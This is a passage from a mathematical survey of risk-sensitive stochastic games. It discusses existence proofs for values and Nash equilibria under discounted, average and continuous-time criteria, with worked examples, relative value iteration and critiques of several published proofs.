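If the functions h_β stay bounded, then (1 − β)W_β(s\*) and h_β both converge along some sequence of discount factors tending to 1, and their limits solve the average-cost equation.

The argument requires h_β to be bounded uniformly in β. Suppose that costs lie between 0 and c_max and that, under the optimal strategies, some path from x to y takes k steps and has probability q. Then W_β(y) exceeds W_β(x) by at most k·c_max + ln(1/q)/θ, whatever β is. In a finite irreducible game, such paths exist between all states, and q has a positive lower bound. In the transient example at θ = 0.5, no path leads from the free state back to the costly one. The difference in W_β between the two states grows like 0.79/(1 − β), so the argument fails.

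With the true discounted sum, multiplying by 1 − β gives the wrong limit. The effective parameter falls from θ towards zero during the game, so (1 − β)W_β(s, θ) tends to the average of the long-run value over all parameters between 0 and θ. For the chain with independent coin flips and θ = 1, this limit is 0.56 instead of 0.62. The right normalisation compares two parameters:

W_β(s\*, θ) − β W_β(s\*, βθ) tends to g.

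In 2014, Basu and Ghosh used the vanishing-discount method for games with countably many states, assuming that the influence of the starting state fades at a uniform rate (uniform ergodicity). They obtained the value (log λ)/θ, where λ is a common Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue. Uniform ergodicity alone does not guarantee this result at every θ, since the transient example is also uniformly ergodic, so anyone applying such a theorem should also check irreducibility or a bound on θ. For finite games, Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 vanishing-discount proof by Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández.

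*Discounted Approximations for Risk-Sensitive Average Criteria in Markov Decision Chains* proves a stronger result for a single decision maker. With finitely many states and any nonzero risk parameter, the discounted approximations converge to the optimal average value regardless of which states can reach which, even when that value depends on the starting state.

Bäuerle and colleagues connect the policies as well as the values, using the true discounted sum. The optimal discounted policy changes over time, but for each step n, using that step's rule forever is optimal for the long-run average if β is close enough to 1. Their proof requires finitely many states and actions and a single decision maker. This exact agreement fails in games with mixed strategies. In the repeated matrix game from the previous section, at γ = −1, player 1's optimal probability of choosing Top is 0.73 under the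 average criterion. Under the discounted criterion with β = 0.99, it is 0.71 at step 10, and it differs slightly from 0.73 at every step after the first, however close β is to 1.

### Contraction of differences

Bäuerle and Rieder avoid discounting and work with differences between states. One round of the undiscounted recursion, in certainty-equivalent form, turns a function W into a function TW. Adding a constant to W adds the same constant to TW, so T cannot be a contraction in the usual sense. But it can shrink a function's span, which is its largest value minus its smallest.

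For any two functions W₁ and W₂, the difference TW₁ − TW₂ in each state lies between two averages of W₁ − W₂ over possible next states, both taken with tilted transition probabilities. If any two of these tilted distributions have at least a fraction α of their probability in common, the span of TW₁ − TW₂ is at most 1 − α times the span of W₁ − W₂. Repeated applications of T then converge up to a constant, which is the average g.

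Risk aversion weakens this overlap. If W has span m, tilting by exp(θW) can reduce a transition probability by a factor of up to exp(θm). The contraction is therefore only local, and the proof has to keep the span bounded from one round to the next. Bäuerle and Rieder do so by restricting |γ| to a small interval around zero, which includes both signs. They cover general state spaces with bounded rewards under three conditions:

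- **Drift:** a Lyapunov function L ≥ 0, which measures how far out a state is, satisfies E[L(s′)] ≤ aL(s) + K with a < 1, and this holds under the tilted transition probabilities too.
- **Minorization:** from every state with L below a certain level, and for every pair of actions, the transition distribution contains a fixed multiple of one common distribution.
- **Integrability:** some exponential moment of L(s′) is finite, so that the tilted probabilities exist.

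Together with Bäuerle and Rieder's continuity and compactness assumptions, these conditions give a stationary saddle point and a unique average value that is the same from every starting state. The drift condition is the hardest to check because it involves unknown value functions. Bäuerle and Rieder simplify it for the case where player 1 is risk-averse, higher states bring higher rewards and better prospects, and L increases with the state. Tilting then moves probability towards lower states, where L is small, so a slightly stronger drift condition on the original probabilities suffices.

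The interval for γ can be much smaller than necessary. The transient example satisfies all three conditions with L = 0, because both states move to the free state with probability at least 0.1. The constants in the proof then guarantee a solution for |γ| up to about 0.018, but solutions exist up to θ = 0.105.

In finite models, a further condition can replace the restriction on γ. Bäuerle and colleagues require that, for some number of steps N, the N-step transition probabilities from any two starting states to the same destination differ by a factor of at most k. The transient example violates this condition because only one of its states can lead to the costly state. Together with the overlap condition, this condition gives a contraction at every γ for a single decision maker. The bound on the span also holds in a zero-sum game. One pair of Markov strategies is optimal from every starting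 state, so the values from any two starting states differ by at most N·c_max + ln(k)/θ.

### Unbounded costs

If costs can grow without limit, as waiting costs in a queue may, the average can be infinite unless the game returns from costly states quickly enough. Ghosh, Golui and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Games for Markov Chains with Risk-Sensitive Average Cost Criterion*, treat countably many states with non-negative costs and work directly with the eigenvalue. They describe both earlier proofs as vanishing-discount arguments, although Bäuerle and Rieder's proof uses the span.

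They assume that every pair of stationary strategies gives an irreducible chain, and that some function L ≥ 1 satisfies

E[L(s′)] ≤ exp(−ℓ(s)) L(s) outside a finite set of states,

for every pair of actions. Here ℓ(s) tends to infinity as s moves outwards, and so does ℓ(s) minus the largest possible value of θc in state s. For bounded costs, a constant larger than θ·c_max can replace ℓ(s). In either case, the game has to return to the finite set faster than the exponential of the cost builds up. They also require a reference state from which every other state is reachable in one step, whatever the players do.

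The proof has four steps:

1. Take a growing sequence of finite sets of states, and stop the game when it leaves the current set.
2. On each finite set, use a nonlinear Krein–Rutman theorem to find an eigenvalue and a non-negative eigenfunction.
3. Rescale each eigenfunction so that it stays below L but touches it inside a fixed finite set. The eigenfunctions then neither explode nor vanish.
4. Pass to the limit, which gives a positive eigenfunction on the whole state space.

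The resulting eigenvalue gives the value of the game. Their theorem also shows that the stationary saddle points are exactly the pairs of strategies that solve the one-step game in every state.

The drift condition is hard to satisfy when costs are unbounded. Suppose level i has cost i and, away from the reference state, the state moves by at most one level at a time. For large i, the probability of moving up from level i must then be below roughly exp(−θ(2i + 1)). At level 10, this bound is less than one in a billion for θ = 1 and about 0.12 for θ = 0.1. A standard queue whose arrival probability does not depend on its length fails the condition for every positive θ.

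Ghosh and colleagues also average the cost over the players' mixed actions before exponentiating. As in the previous section, this shortcut can invalidate the minimax step, here if the cost depends on player 1's action. Suppose that player 1's first action costs 0 and the second costs 1, that θ = 1, and that the expected value of h at the next state is

| | Player 2: first action | Player 2: second action |
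|---|---|---|
| Player 1: first action | 2e | e |
| Player 1: second action | 1 | 2 |

With the averaged cost in the exponent, the lowest upper bound player 1 can guarantee on the expression is 4.56, and the highest lower bound player 2 can guarantee is 4.08, so this one-step game has no value. Exponentiating each cost before averaging gives a matrix with rows (2e, e) and (e, 2e), whose value is 1.5e, about 4.08.

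### Choosing a method and checking the solution

For a finite game, the irreducibility test should come first. If the game passes, a solution exists at every θ. If it fails, the contraction argument can still give a solution for small θ, provided all transition distributions share some probability mass. For larger θ, the value will probably depend on the starting state, so it is better to compute finite-horizon values for each one. For infinitely many states with bounded rewards, Bäuerle and Rieder's conditions are the natural choice, again for small |γ|. Unbounded costs require a drift condition like that of Ghosh and colleagues, with the corrected treatment of mixing if player 1's actions affect the cost.

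Relative value iteration computes the solution and also provides a check on it:

1. Set W(s) = 0 in every state.
2. In each state, solve the one-step game whose costs are c(s, a, b) plus the certainty equivalent of W(s′). Call its value TW(s) and store the mixed actions.
3. Compute TW(s) − W(s) for every state. The value of the game lies between the smallest and the largest of these numbers.
4. If the gap between them is small enough, stop. Otherwise replace W with the average of W and TW, subtract its value at a reference state, and return to step 2.

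The bounds in step 3 follow from the same argument as the saddle point. If player 2 uses the stored actions, each step multiplies the expected product by at least exp(θm), where m is the smallest difference, so player 2 guarantees an average of at least m. Player 1 can likewise use the stored actions to keep the average at or below the largest difference, so both stored strategies are optimal to within the gap between the bounds. In the defender's game at θ = 1, the first three rounds give the intervals 0 to 1, 0.20 to 0.90 and 0.36 to 0.85, which narrow towards 0.75.

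Averaging W with TW prevents cycling. If two states with costs 0 and 1 alternate deterministically, plain iteration from W = 0 makes TW − W alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0) forever. With averaging, both entries of TW − W equal 0.5 in the second round. In a finite game, the averaged iteration converges whenever the Shapley equation has a solution, because T never increases the largest gap between two functions.

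*The Value Iteration Algorithm in Risk-Sensitive Average Markov Decision Chains* proves a similar result for a single decision maker. If the optimality equation has a solution, finitely many iterations approximate the optimal average to within any tolerance and yield a nearly optimal stationary policy. For games, Chen and colleagues provide two-sided bounds on the value and a stopping rule. They guarantee approximate saddle points only for small θ, but the bounds in step 3 certify the stored strategies at any θ once the gap between the bounds is small.

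If the gap stops shrinking, the value may depend on the starting state. In the transient example at θ = 0.5, the difference is always 0 in the free state and tends to 0.79 in the costly state, so the gap does not shrink to 0.

The certainty equivalent per step over n steps differs from g by at most the span of W divided by n, so the span can be used to check whether a horizon is long enough for g to be a good approximation. In the defender's game at θ = 1, the span is about 2.2, so 100 steps are enough to come within 0.03 of g. For the chain with a one-in-a-million restart at θ = 0.5, the span is about 26, and the same accuracy can take nearly 900 steps.

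Simulation cannot reliably replace these checks. In the chain that stays in its current state with probability 0.9, almost every long simulation has an average cost near 0.5. The paths that raise the certainty equivalent to 0.90 per step at θ = 1 have costs close to 1 at nearly every step, and they become exponentially rarer as the simulation gets longer.

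## Proving that a Nash equilibrium exists when players differ in risk attitude

A single Shapley equation solves a zero-sum game because one player minimises what the other maximises. If players have separate costs, or the same stakes but different risk parameters, each has their own value, which depends on the others' strategies. Existence proofs therefore show that there are strategies that are best responses to one another.

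### The best-response proof

Suppose two players have costs c₁ and c₂, risk parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and a common discount factor β. If player 2 commits to a Markov strategy ν, player 1 faces a one-player problem. Write V₁(s, t) for the lowest exponential value of player 1's discounted costs from step t on. It satisfies

V₁(s, t) = min over μ of Σ μ(a) νₜ(b | s) exp(θ₁βᵗ c₁(s, a, b)) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) V₁(s′, t + 1),

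where the first sum runs over all actions a and b. Time appears in the equation because discounting shrinks the parameter and because player 2's mixed actions may change from step to step. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Fix the strategies of all players but one.
2. Solve the remaining player's equation. The best-response set consists of all Markov strategies that use a minimising mixed action in every state at every step.
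3. Show that this set is non-empty, convex and closed.
4. Show that limits preserve best responses. If the opponents' strategies converge, and the player's best responses to them converge too, the limit must be a best response to the limit.
5. Combine the best-response sets of all players and apply Fan's fixed-point theorem. It provides a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, which is a Nash equilibrium.

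Fan's theorem extends Kakutani's to infinitely many dimensions. The proof needs this extension because a strategy for infinitely many states or steps is an infinite list of mixed actions.

The best-response set is non-empty because a continuous function on a compact set has a minimum. It is convex because the exponential makes the expression to be minimised linear in μ, so if two mixed actions attain the minimum, every mixture of them does too. This step fails for variance penalties and CVaR, as earlier examples showed.

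The linearity holds for one mixed action at a time but not for a whole strategy, because the probabilities in a player's mixed actions at different steps are multiplied together. The best-response set must therefore include only strategies that choose optimally in every state, even states the game never reaches. Suppose that a player can stop at a cost of 1 or continue for free to a second state, where the choice is between costs of 1 and 5. The plans "stop, and plan to choose 5" and "continue, and choose 1" are both optimal from the first state, but mixing them evenly in each state incurs the cost of 5 with probability 1/4. Requiring optimal choices in every state excludes the first plan and also makes the result an equilibrium from every starting state.

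Basu and Ghosh write out the proof for two players with the same θ and describe the extension to more players as routine. The proof is no harder when the players' parameters differ, because player i's equation contains only cᵢ, θᵢ and the probabilities of the others' actions, and no step compares one player's exponential value with another's. A risk-seeking player maximises the exponential value instead of minimising it, which preserves linearity.

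The one-step matrix game from earlier shows how the players' risk parameters interact. If player 1 chooses Top, player 2 pays player 1 either 5 (Left) or 3 (Right). If player 1 chooses Bottom, player 2 pays either 2 (Left) or 4 (Right). In the zero-sum version with γ = −1, player 1 chose Top with probability 0.73. If player 2 is risk-averse too, with γ₂ = −1, player 1 has to choose Top with probability 1/(1 + exp(−γ₂)) = 0.27 to keep player 2 indifferent. Player 1's own parameter instead determines player 2's mixture, which still puts probability 0.20 on Left. Player 1 values the game at 3.19 and player 2 values it at −3.81, so both would prefer a sure payment from player 2 to player 1 of any amount between 3.19 and 3.81 to playing.

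The theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but it gives no method for finding one or choosing among several. For some turn-based games, it is undecidable whether any equilibrium gives the players values in prescribed ranges.

### Discounted costs on a countable state space

Basu and Ghosh's theorem for discounted costs covers games with countably many states and compact action sets. If costs are bounded, and costs and transition probabilities are continuous in the actions, the game has a Nash equilibrium in Markov strategies for every θ > 0. The bound on costs can be any finite size, and states need not be reachable from one another.

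Discounting makes these weak assumptions sufficient. The total discounted cost is at most c_max/(1 − β), so the exponential value is finite and the distant future contributes little to it. A small change in the opponent's strategy only slightly changes the distribution of any finite stretch of play, and therefore the player's value. Step 4 requires this continuity.

Countability matters because it makes a Markov strategy a list with one mixed action for each state and step. If strategies converge when every entry in the list converges, the set of all strategies is compact. No equally simple notion of convergence works with uncountably many states.

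The equilibrium strategies generally depend on time, for the same reason as in zero-sum games. Discounting shrinks all players' risk parameters by the same factor, so a player who starts out ten times as risk-averse as another stays ten times as risk-averse, even as both approach risk neutrality.

### Average costs and the limit on their size

Under the long-run average criterion, the players can use stationary strategies, as in zero-sum games. Each player's best-response problem becomes a multiplicative Poisson equation with a minimum over that player's mixed actions. The fixed-point argument is the same as before. The hard part is proving that the equation has a bounded solution and that this solution varies continuously with the opponent's strategy. Basu and Ghosh describe these two steps as the key contributions of their average-cost analysis.

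Earlier work on a single decision maker had often assumed that costs grow without limit towards the edge of the state space, which keeps the solution bounded from below. Basu and Ghosh reject this assumption for games because it would favour one of the players. Their theorem instead requires that:

- every pair of stationary strategies gives an irreducible and aperiodic chain,
- the distributions of the next state from any two states, under any actions, have at least a fixed fraction of their probability in common,
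- no cost exceeds ln(R₀)/(3Θ) in absolute value, where Θ is the largest risk parameter considered and R₀ describes how quickly the game returns to a reference state.

The overlap condition, which makes the chain uniformly ergodic, is strong for an infinite state space. It rules out a queue whose length changes by at most one per step, because queues of length 3 and 10 cannot reach the same length in one step.

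To solve the equation, Basu and Ghosh divide play into cycles that begin and end at the reference state. For fixed strategies, they look for the charge per step, g, at which

E[exp(θ(cost of the cycle − g × length of the cycle))] = 1.

This g is the average cost. For example, the earlier chain moves to a state with cost 0 or 1 with equal probability. A cycle of length n that starts in the cost-0 state has probability 2⁻ⁿ and total cost n − 1. At θ = 1 the condition gives g = ln((1 + e)/2), about 0.62, which agrees with the eigenvalue calculation.

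The method works only if long cycles are rare enough to offset the exponential of their cost. Let T be the time until the game next visits the reference state, and let R₀ be a number above 1 for which E[R₀ᵀ] is below the same bound for every starting state and every pair of stationary strategies. If the game moves to the reference state with probability at least p at every step, any R₀ below 1/(1 − p) works. The cost limit contains a 3 because the cost of a step minus g can be twice the largest cost, and the continuity proof adds a margin of up to one more times the largest cost.

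With R₀ = 1.5 and Θ = 1, the limit is ln(1.5)/3, or about 0.135. Subtracting a constant from all of a player's costs does not change the equilibria, so the costs can span a range of 0.27. With Θ = 0.1, the range is 2.7.

If every pair of stationary strategies in a finite game gives an irreducible chain, the cost limit is unnecessary. The best-response equation then has a positive solution for every θ. This solution is unique up to a constant factor and varies continuously with the opponent's strategy. Steps 3 to 5 therefore apply without change.

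The game between the defender and the attacker of two sites is of this kind. For the cost limit, the natural reference state is the one in which both sites work. The slowest return is from an outage at B, which ends with probability 1/4 per step, so R₀ must be below 4/3. With costs of 0 and 1, Basu and Ghosh's theorem then covers θ up to only about 0.19. But equilibria exist at θ = 1, including when the attacker has a different attitude to the same damage:

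| Attacker's γ | Defender guards A | Attacker chooses A | Defender's average cost | Attacker's average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the zero-sum case) | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

A risk-averse attacker gives less weight to the rare, very long outages at B and so finds A relatively more attractive. The defender has to guard A more often to keep the attacker indifferent. A defender who misjudges the attacker's risk attitude will therefore guard the sites in the wrong proportions, even if the rest of the model is correct. The attacker's mixture stays the same because it depends on the defender's parameter, which is θ = 1 in every row.

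This method needs some restriction when there are infinitely many states. One example has a free state and costly states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a cost of 1 per step. The game stays in costly state n with probability 0.9(1 − 1/n) and otherwise returns to the free state. From the free state, it moves to costly state n with probability 2⁻ⁿ/100 and otherwise stays. This chain satisfies the first two conditions, but its multiplicative Poisson equation has no positive solution for θ above about 0.108. For such θ, the costly states require a growth rate of at least 0.9 exp(θ), and no rate that high satisfies the equation in the free state. Basu and Ghosh's limit allows θ up to about 0.070 here, which is not far below the point where the method fails.

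### Unbounded costs and general state spaces

For countably many states, stationary equilibria also exist under the average criterion with some unbounded costs. As with the cycles above, the proof studies the exponential of the cost up to a first passage, and it solves each player's optimality equation. The equilibrium holds even against opponents who use the whole history. One application is a controlled population with no upper limit on its size. Costs in such a model cannot be bounded, so conditions on its dynamics must replace a bound. Ghosh, Golui and colleagues (2021), in *Nonzero-sum risk-sensitive continuous-time stochastic games with ergodic costs*, obtain a continuous-time counterpart under a Lyapunov condition.

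Uncountable state spaces are harder. *Nonzero-sum Discrete-time Stochastic Games with Risk-sensitive Ergodic Cost Criterion* (Bose, Pal and colleagues, 2024) studies average costs on Polish spaces, which include intervals and Euclidean space. It assumes bounded costs and the same kind of overlap as Basu and Ghosh, but replaces their limit on costs with a condition on transitions. For any pair of actions, the probability densities of reaching a given next state from two different current states may differ by a factor of at most κ. At θ = 1, with costs between 0 and c_max, the differences between states in a player's best-response problem are then at most ln κ + 3c_max, whatever the opponent does. The span contraction described earlier therefore gives a solution to the best-response equation without requiring θ to be small.

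The condition on κ is also restrictive. The defender's game violates it because an outage at A can continue at the next step, but an outage at B cannot turn directly into one at A.

To apply Fan's theorem, Bose and colleagues further assume that transition probabilities and costs are additive, meaning that each is the sum of one part that depends on player 1's action and another that depends on player 2's. They add this assumption because, on an uncountable state space, strategies form a compact set only under a weaker notion of convergence, that of averages over states, and coordination between the players can be lost in those averages.

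For example, let the state be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and suppose that in the m-th pair of strategies both players play the m-th binary digit of the state. As m grows, each player's strategy converges in this sense to tossing a fair coin in every state. The players' actions always match along the sequence, but in the limit they toss separate coins and match only half the time. Additive costs avoid this problem for risk-neutral players. If a player's cost is the sum of the two actions, its mean is 1 both along the sequence and in the limit.

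It does not help in the same way under the exponential criterion, because the exponential turns the sum into a product. In the example, the average of exp(cost) is (1 + e²)/2, about 4.19, for every m, but about 3.46 for two independent coins. Bose and colleagues claim in their proof that the exponential cost converges in each state, which is false here because the digit in a given state keeps switching between 0 and 1.

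Their solution of the one-player problem does not depend on this step, but the proof that an equilibrium exists does. The argument can be repaired if each player's cost depends only on the state. The expression in the best-response equation is then again a sum with one term for each player's action, and averages over states are enough. For costs that depend on actions, the theorem needs a different proof.

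Existence results for risk-neutral players have similar restrictions. Bose and colleagues list three earlier results for average costs on general state spaces. One assumes additive rewards and transitions, another assumes that every transition distribution is a combination of finitely many fixed distributions, and the third proves only that approximate equilibria exist.

### Stationary equilibria under the nested criterion

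Players with discounted costs can have stationary equilibria if they use the nested criterion, because their parameters do not shrink. For finitely many states and actions, the proof adapts an argument that A. M. Fink published in 1964 for risk-neutral players. In terms of rewards between 0 and r_max:

1. Start with a guess Vᵢ(s) between 0 and r_max/(1 − β) for every player and state, together with a mixed action for every player and state.
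2. In each state, form the one-step game in which player i receives rᵢ(s, a, b) + β ρ(Vᵢ(s′); γᵢ).
3. Replace each Vᵢ(s) with the highest certainty equivalent that player i can achieve in this game against the others' current mixed actions.
4. Replace each mixed action with the set of all mixed actions that achieve it.

The new values stay in the same range and vary continuously with the guess. The sets of optimal mixed actions are convex, again because the exponential value is linear in a player's own mixed action. Kakutani's theorem therefore gives values and mixed actions that the procedure leaves unchanged. At this fixed point, Vᵢ solves player i's nested optimality equation against the others' stationary strategies. The operator in that equation is a contraction, so Vᵢ is the best value player i can achieve, and the mixed actions form a stationary Nash equilibrium. Each γᵢ appears only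 in player i's own calculations, so the players can have any combination of risk attitudes.

The binary digits illustrate why the argument does not extend to a continuum of states. A resource extraction game avoids this difficulty through its special structure. Two players share a stock s, such as the fish in a fishery, and consume amounts a and b. The next stock is random, and its distribution depends only on the remainder s − a − b. Both players have the same bounded, strictly concave utility of consumption and the same negative γ, and they apply the nested criterion to future utility. This game has a stationary equilibrium in which both players use the same pure strategy.

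The proof considers only strategies under which the remainder never falls as the stock rises. When a sequence of these strategies converges, it does so at nearly every stock level, not just on average, which lets the proof take limits. The transitions must also satisfy one of two sets of conditions. The first requires the next stock to have a continuous distribution whenever something remains. The second requires that a larger remainder make larger stocks more likely, and that each possible next stock have positive probability for at most countably many remainders. The second set can hold even when the next stock is a deterministic function of the remainder. The first set holds, for example, when the next stock is ω times the remainder raised to a power between 0 and 1, with ω uniform between 0 and 1.

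The proof relies on symmetry between the players. It computes how much one player would leave, given the other's consumption, and then divides the rest equally between them. An equal division would generally not be an equilibrium if the players had different values of γ, so the theorem covers risk-averse players only when they share the same γ.

Without such structure, even risk-neutral discounted games on a continuum of states can lack a stationary equilibrium, as Yehuda Levy showed by example in 2013. We should therefore not expect a general existence theorem for stationary equilibria under the nested criterion. Under the discounted sum, a stationary equilibrium can fail to exist even with a single state, as the repeated matrix game shows, so the more relevant question is whether equilibria in time-dependent Markov strategies exist on uncountable state spaces. Basu and Ghosh leave general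 state spaces to future work, and Bose and colleagues treat only average costs.

### Very large populations

With many players, a Nash equilibrium may exist but be too complicated to compute or use, since each player's best response can depend on everyone's state. Mean-field games simplify the problem by replacing the other players with a distribution of their states. *Discrete-time Risk-sensitive Mean-field Games* (Saldi, Başar and Raginsky, 2018) studies N identical players who minimise the certainty equivalent of their discounted costs. Each player has its own state and affects the others' costs and transitions only through the distribution of all players' states.

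A mean-field equilibrium consists of a strategy and a sequence of population distributions, one for each step. The strategy is optimal for a player who takes the sequence as given, and the sequence is the one that results if everyone uses the strategy. Saldi and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists if costs are bounded, the action set is compact, costs and transitions are continuous, and the population cannot spread out too quickly over the state space.

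The proof also uses a fixed-point theorem, but it works with joint distributions of states and actions instead of strategies. A joint distribution is optimal if it puts all its probability on state-action pairs that attain the minimum in the exponential recursion. Mixing two such distributions preserves both this property and the requirement that the population evolve consistently. The set of candidates is therefore convex, and Kakutani's theorem applies.

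For large but finite N, the mean-field strategy is approximately a Nash equilibrium. For every ε > 0, there is a population size beyond which no player can lower their exponential value by more than ε by deviating alone. Since costs are non-negative, the exponential value is at least 1, so such a deviation lowers the certainty equivalent by at most ε/θ. The theorem covers only deviations to Markov strategies that depend on the player's own state, and it gives no bound on how large N must be.

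The exponential makes both parts of the proof harder. Unlike the risk-neutral recursion, the multiplicative one is not a contraction, so Saldi and colleagues first have to develop the theory of exponential decision problems whose costs and transitions vary over time. They approximate the infinite horizon by a finite one, and the constant in their error bound contains a factor of exp(θc_max/(1 − β)), which is about 22,000 for θ = 1, c_max = 1 and β = 0.9. The lack of contraction is partly due to the multiplicative form, since the recursion for certainty equivalents does contract once the state includes the risk parameter θ.

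The approximation for finite N is harder to prove. In the risk-neutral case, the expected sum of costs depends only on the distribution of the player's state and action at each step, so it is enough to show that each of these distributions approaches its mean-field limit. The expected exponential of the sum also depends on the joint distribution of costs across steps. Saldi and colleagues solve this by adding the player's accumulated discounted cost to the state. The exponential value then depends only on the distribution of this larger state at the end of the horizon, so they can use the risk-neutral method.

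Risk aversion slows convergence to the mean-field limit, as a simple example shows. Suppose each of N players falls ill independently with probability 0.1, and everyone's total cost is 10 times the fraction who are ill. The mean cost is 1 for every N, and in the limit the cost is exactly 1. At θ = 1, the certainty equivalent is 1.59 for 10 players, 1.05 for 100 and 1.005 for 1,000. The limit therefore gives a risk-neutral player the right value at any N, but it is accurate for a risk-averse player only when the population is fairly large. Risk from the crowd disappears in the limit, but risk from the player's own state remains, so θ still affects the equilibrium strategy.

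The approximation theorem also requires the equilibrium strategy to vary continuously with the state, which can be hard to check. Saldi and colleagues suggest guaranteeing continuity by making the optimal action unique. They state that it is unique if costs and transition densities are convex in the action, but this is not sufficient, because the product of two convex functions need not be convex. For example, suppose a player with θ = 1 can pay any amount a between 0 and 1 now to avoid, with probability a, a later cost worth 1 today. Paying 0 or 1 leads to a sure total cost of 1, while any amount in between leaves the player with a gamble and is worse, so there are two optimal actions.

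All players in this model are identical and share one θ, so differences in risk attitude require several populations. *Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (Jeloka, Ganguly and Tsiotras, 2026) proves that equilibria exist in a game between several large populations that can be risk-averse to different degrees, with finitely many states, actions and steps. Each population maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of possible paths for the other populations, so its risk aversion is not entropic. A path belongs to the set if those populations could follow it and if, at every step, it stays within a total-variation distance ε of the expected path.

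This criterion resembles the dual formula for the certainty equivalent, in which an imagined opponent also distorts probabilities. Here, however, the opponent faces a fixed limit instead of a relative-entropy penalty and can distort only the behaviour of other populations. Each player takes the expectation over the randomness in their own state, so players are risk-neutral when ε = 0.

Jeloka and colleagues also show that under fictitious play, in which players repeatedly respond to the average of past behaviour, the gain from deviating tends to zero. Their theorems don't cover populations with different entropic parameters. The existence proof by Saldi and colleagues should extend to that case, because each population's optimality condition would contain only that population's θ. The extension would still have to be written out, and the approximation for finite populations would need a separate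 proof.

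## Continuous-time games and linear-quadratic games

In the games so far, players act at fixed steps, but in many models the state can change at any moment, for example when a machine fails or a customer arrives. The one-step recursion then becomes a differential equation, and players' own randomising no longer adds risk. If the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian, the game has explicit solutions, which show exactly where the certainty equivalent becomes infinite.

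### From a recursion to a differential equation

In a controlled jump chain, the game stays in a state for a random time and then jumps to another. Jumps from s to s′ occur at rate q(s′ | s, a, b), so the probability of a jump to s′ within a short time h is about hq(s′ | s, a, b). The diagonal term q(s | s, a, b) is minus the total rate of leaving s. Player 1 pays at the rate c(s, a, b), and ψ(t, s) is the exponential value with time t left.

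Over a short time h, the cost multiplies the exponential value by about 1 + θhc, and possible jumps change it by about h Σ q ψ. If we put both into the exponential Shapley equation, subtract ψ(t, s), divide by h and let h tend to zero, we get the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) equation,

∂ψ(t, s)/∂t = val [ θ c(s, a, b) ψ(t, s) + Σₛ′ q(s′ | s, a, b) ψ(t, s′) ], with ψ(0, s) = 1.

For positive θ, player 1 minimises and player 2 maximises. Each state still has one matrix game, but the game's value is now the rate at which ψ changes.

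The cost enters the bracket linearly, so in continuous time it is correct to average it over mixed actions before exponentiating, although this was an error in discrete time. This works because players can randomise afresh at every moment, and the random outcomes average out. In the earlier matrix game with rewards 5, 3, 2 and 4, the value at γ = −1 is 3.19 for a single round. It rises to 3.46 if the game is played over ten rounds with a tenth of the rewards in each, and to 3.5, the risk-neutral value, in the continuous limit.

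The risk from the jumps remains. For the long-run average, the HJI equation becomes an eigenvalue equation with λψ(s) on the left, and the risk-sensitive average cost is λ/θ. Suppose that the state switches between costs of 0 and 1 at the same rate in both directions. At θ = 1, the risk-sensitive average cost is 0.91 for a switching rate of 0.1, 0.62 for a rate of 1 and 0.51 for a rate of 10. The mean cost is 0.5 at every rate.

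With discounting at rate α, the risk parameter shrinks continuously to θe^(−αt). The exponential value then depends on θ and s, and the equation is

αθ ∂ψ(θ, s)/∂θ = val [ θ c(s, a, b) ψ(θ, s) + Σₛ′ q(s′ | s, a, b) ψ(θ, s′) ], with ψ(0, s) = 1.

The derivative replaces the shift from γ to βγ in the discrete recursion, and the condition at θ = 0 rules out constant multiples of the solution.

### Zero-sum games on jump chains

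*Zero-Sum Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Games for Continuous Time Markov Chains* (Ghosh, Kumar and Pal, 2016) solves the discounted equation for countably many states, compact action sets, and bounded costs and jump rates. The factor αθ vanishes at θ = 0, so the proof starts from a small positive θ, extends the solution over short intervals by a contraction argument, and then lets the starting value tend to zero. If both players use at time t the mixed actions that are optimal for parameter θe^(−αt), their Markov strategies form a saddle point.

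For the long-run average, they assume that every pair of stationary strategies gives an irreducible chain, and that some function W ≥ 1, which grows without limit, satisfies

Σₛ′ q(s′ | s, a, b) W(s′) ≤ −2δ W(s) outside a finite set of states, for some δ > 0.

This condition does not guarantee a positive solution of the eigenvalue equation, because it does not relate the drift to the costs. In a continuous-time version of the earlier example with infinitely many costly states, each of these states costs 1 per unit of time. The game moves from costly state n to the free state at rate 0.1 + 1/n and back at rate 2⁻ⁿ/100. The condition holds, but no positive solution exists for θ above 0.102. Anyone using a large θ should therefore check that the drift is stronger than θ times the largest cost.

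*Zero-sum risk-sensitive continuous-time stochastic games with unbounded payoff and transition rates* covers finite-horizon games with general (Borel) state and action spaces, and allows opponents to use the whole history. It requires a function V₀ ≥ 1 whose expected value grows at most exponentially over time. Jump rates can grow as fast as a constant multiple of V₀, but payoffs can grow only as fast as the square root of ln V₀.

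The limit on payoffs is stricter than necessary. In a queue with a constant arrival rate and a bounded service rate, V₀ can grow at most exponentially with the queue's length. The theorem therefore covers waiting costs that grow like the square root of the length, but not costs proportional to it. Yet the exponential value of proportional costs is finite over any finite horizon, because the number of arrivals has a Poisson distribution, whose exponential moments are all finite.

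### Nash equilibria on jump chains

When players have separate costs, each has an equation of the same form with the other's strategy held fixed. *Nonzero-Sum Risk Sensitive Stochastic Games for Continuous Time Markov Chains* (Ghosh, Kumar and Pal, 2016) proves that equilibria in Markov strategies exist for discounted costs if costs and jump rates are additive in the players' actions. Because time is continuous, strategies can vary ever faster over time and lose their coordination in the limit, as in the example with binary digits. Additivity solves this problem because costs enter the equations linearly, unlike in discrete time.

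For long-run average costs, stationary strategies are enough and additivity is unnecessary, but the result in the same paper requires a Lyapunov condition and small costs. Ghosh, Golui and colleagues later dropped the small-cost condition and allowed both costs and jump rates to be unbounded. They solve each player's eigenvalue equation through growing finite sets of states, as in the discrete-time zero-sum proof, and then apply Fan's fixed-point theorem. The stationary equilibria are exactly the strategy pairs that solve the coupled equations. They set θ = 1, but multiplying each player's costs by that player's θ covers other values of θ.

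Its main condition compares drift with cost. For some W ≥ 1 and every pair of actions,

Σₛ′ q(s′ | s, a, b) W(s′) ≤ −ℓ(s) W(s) outside a finite set of states.

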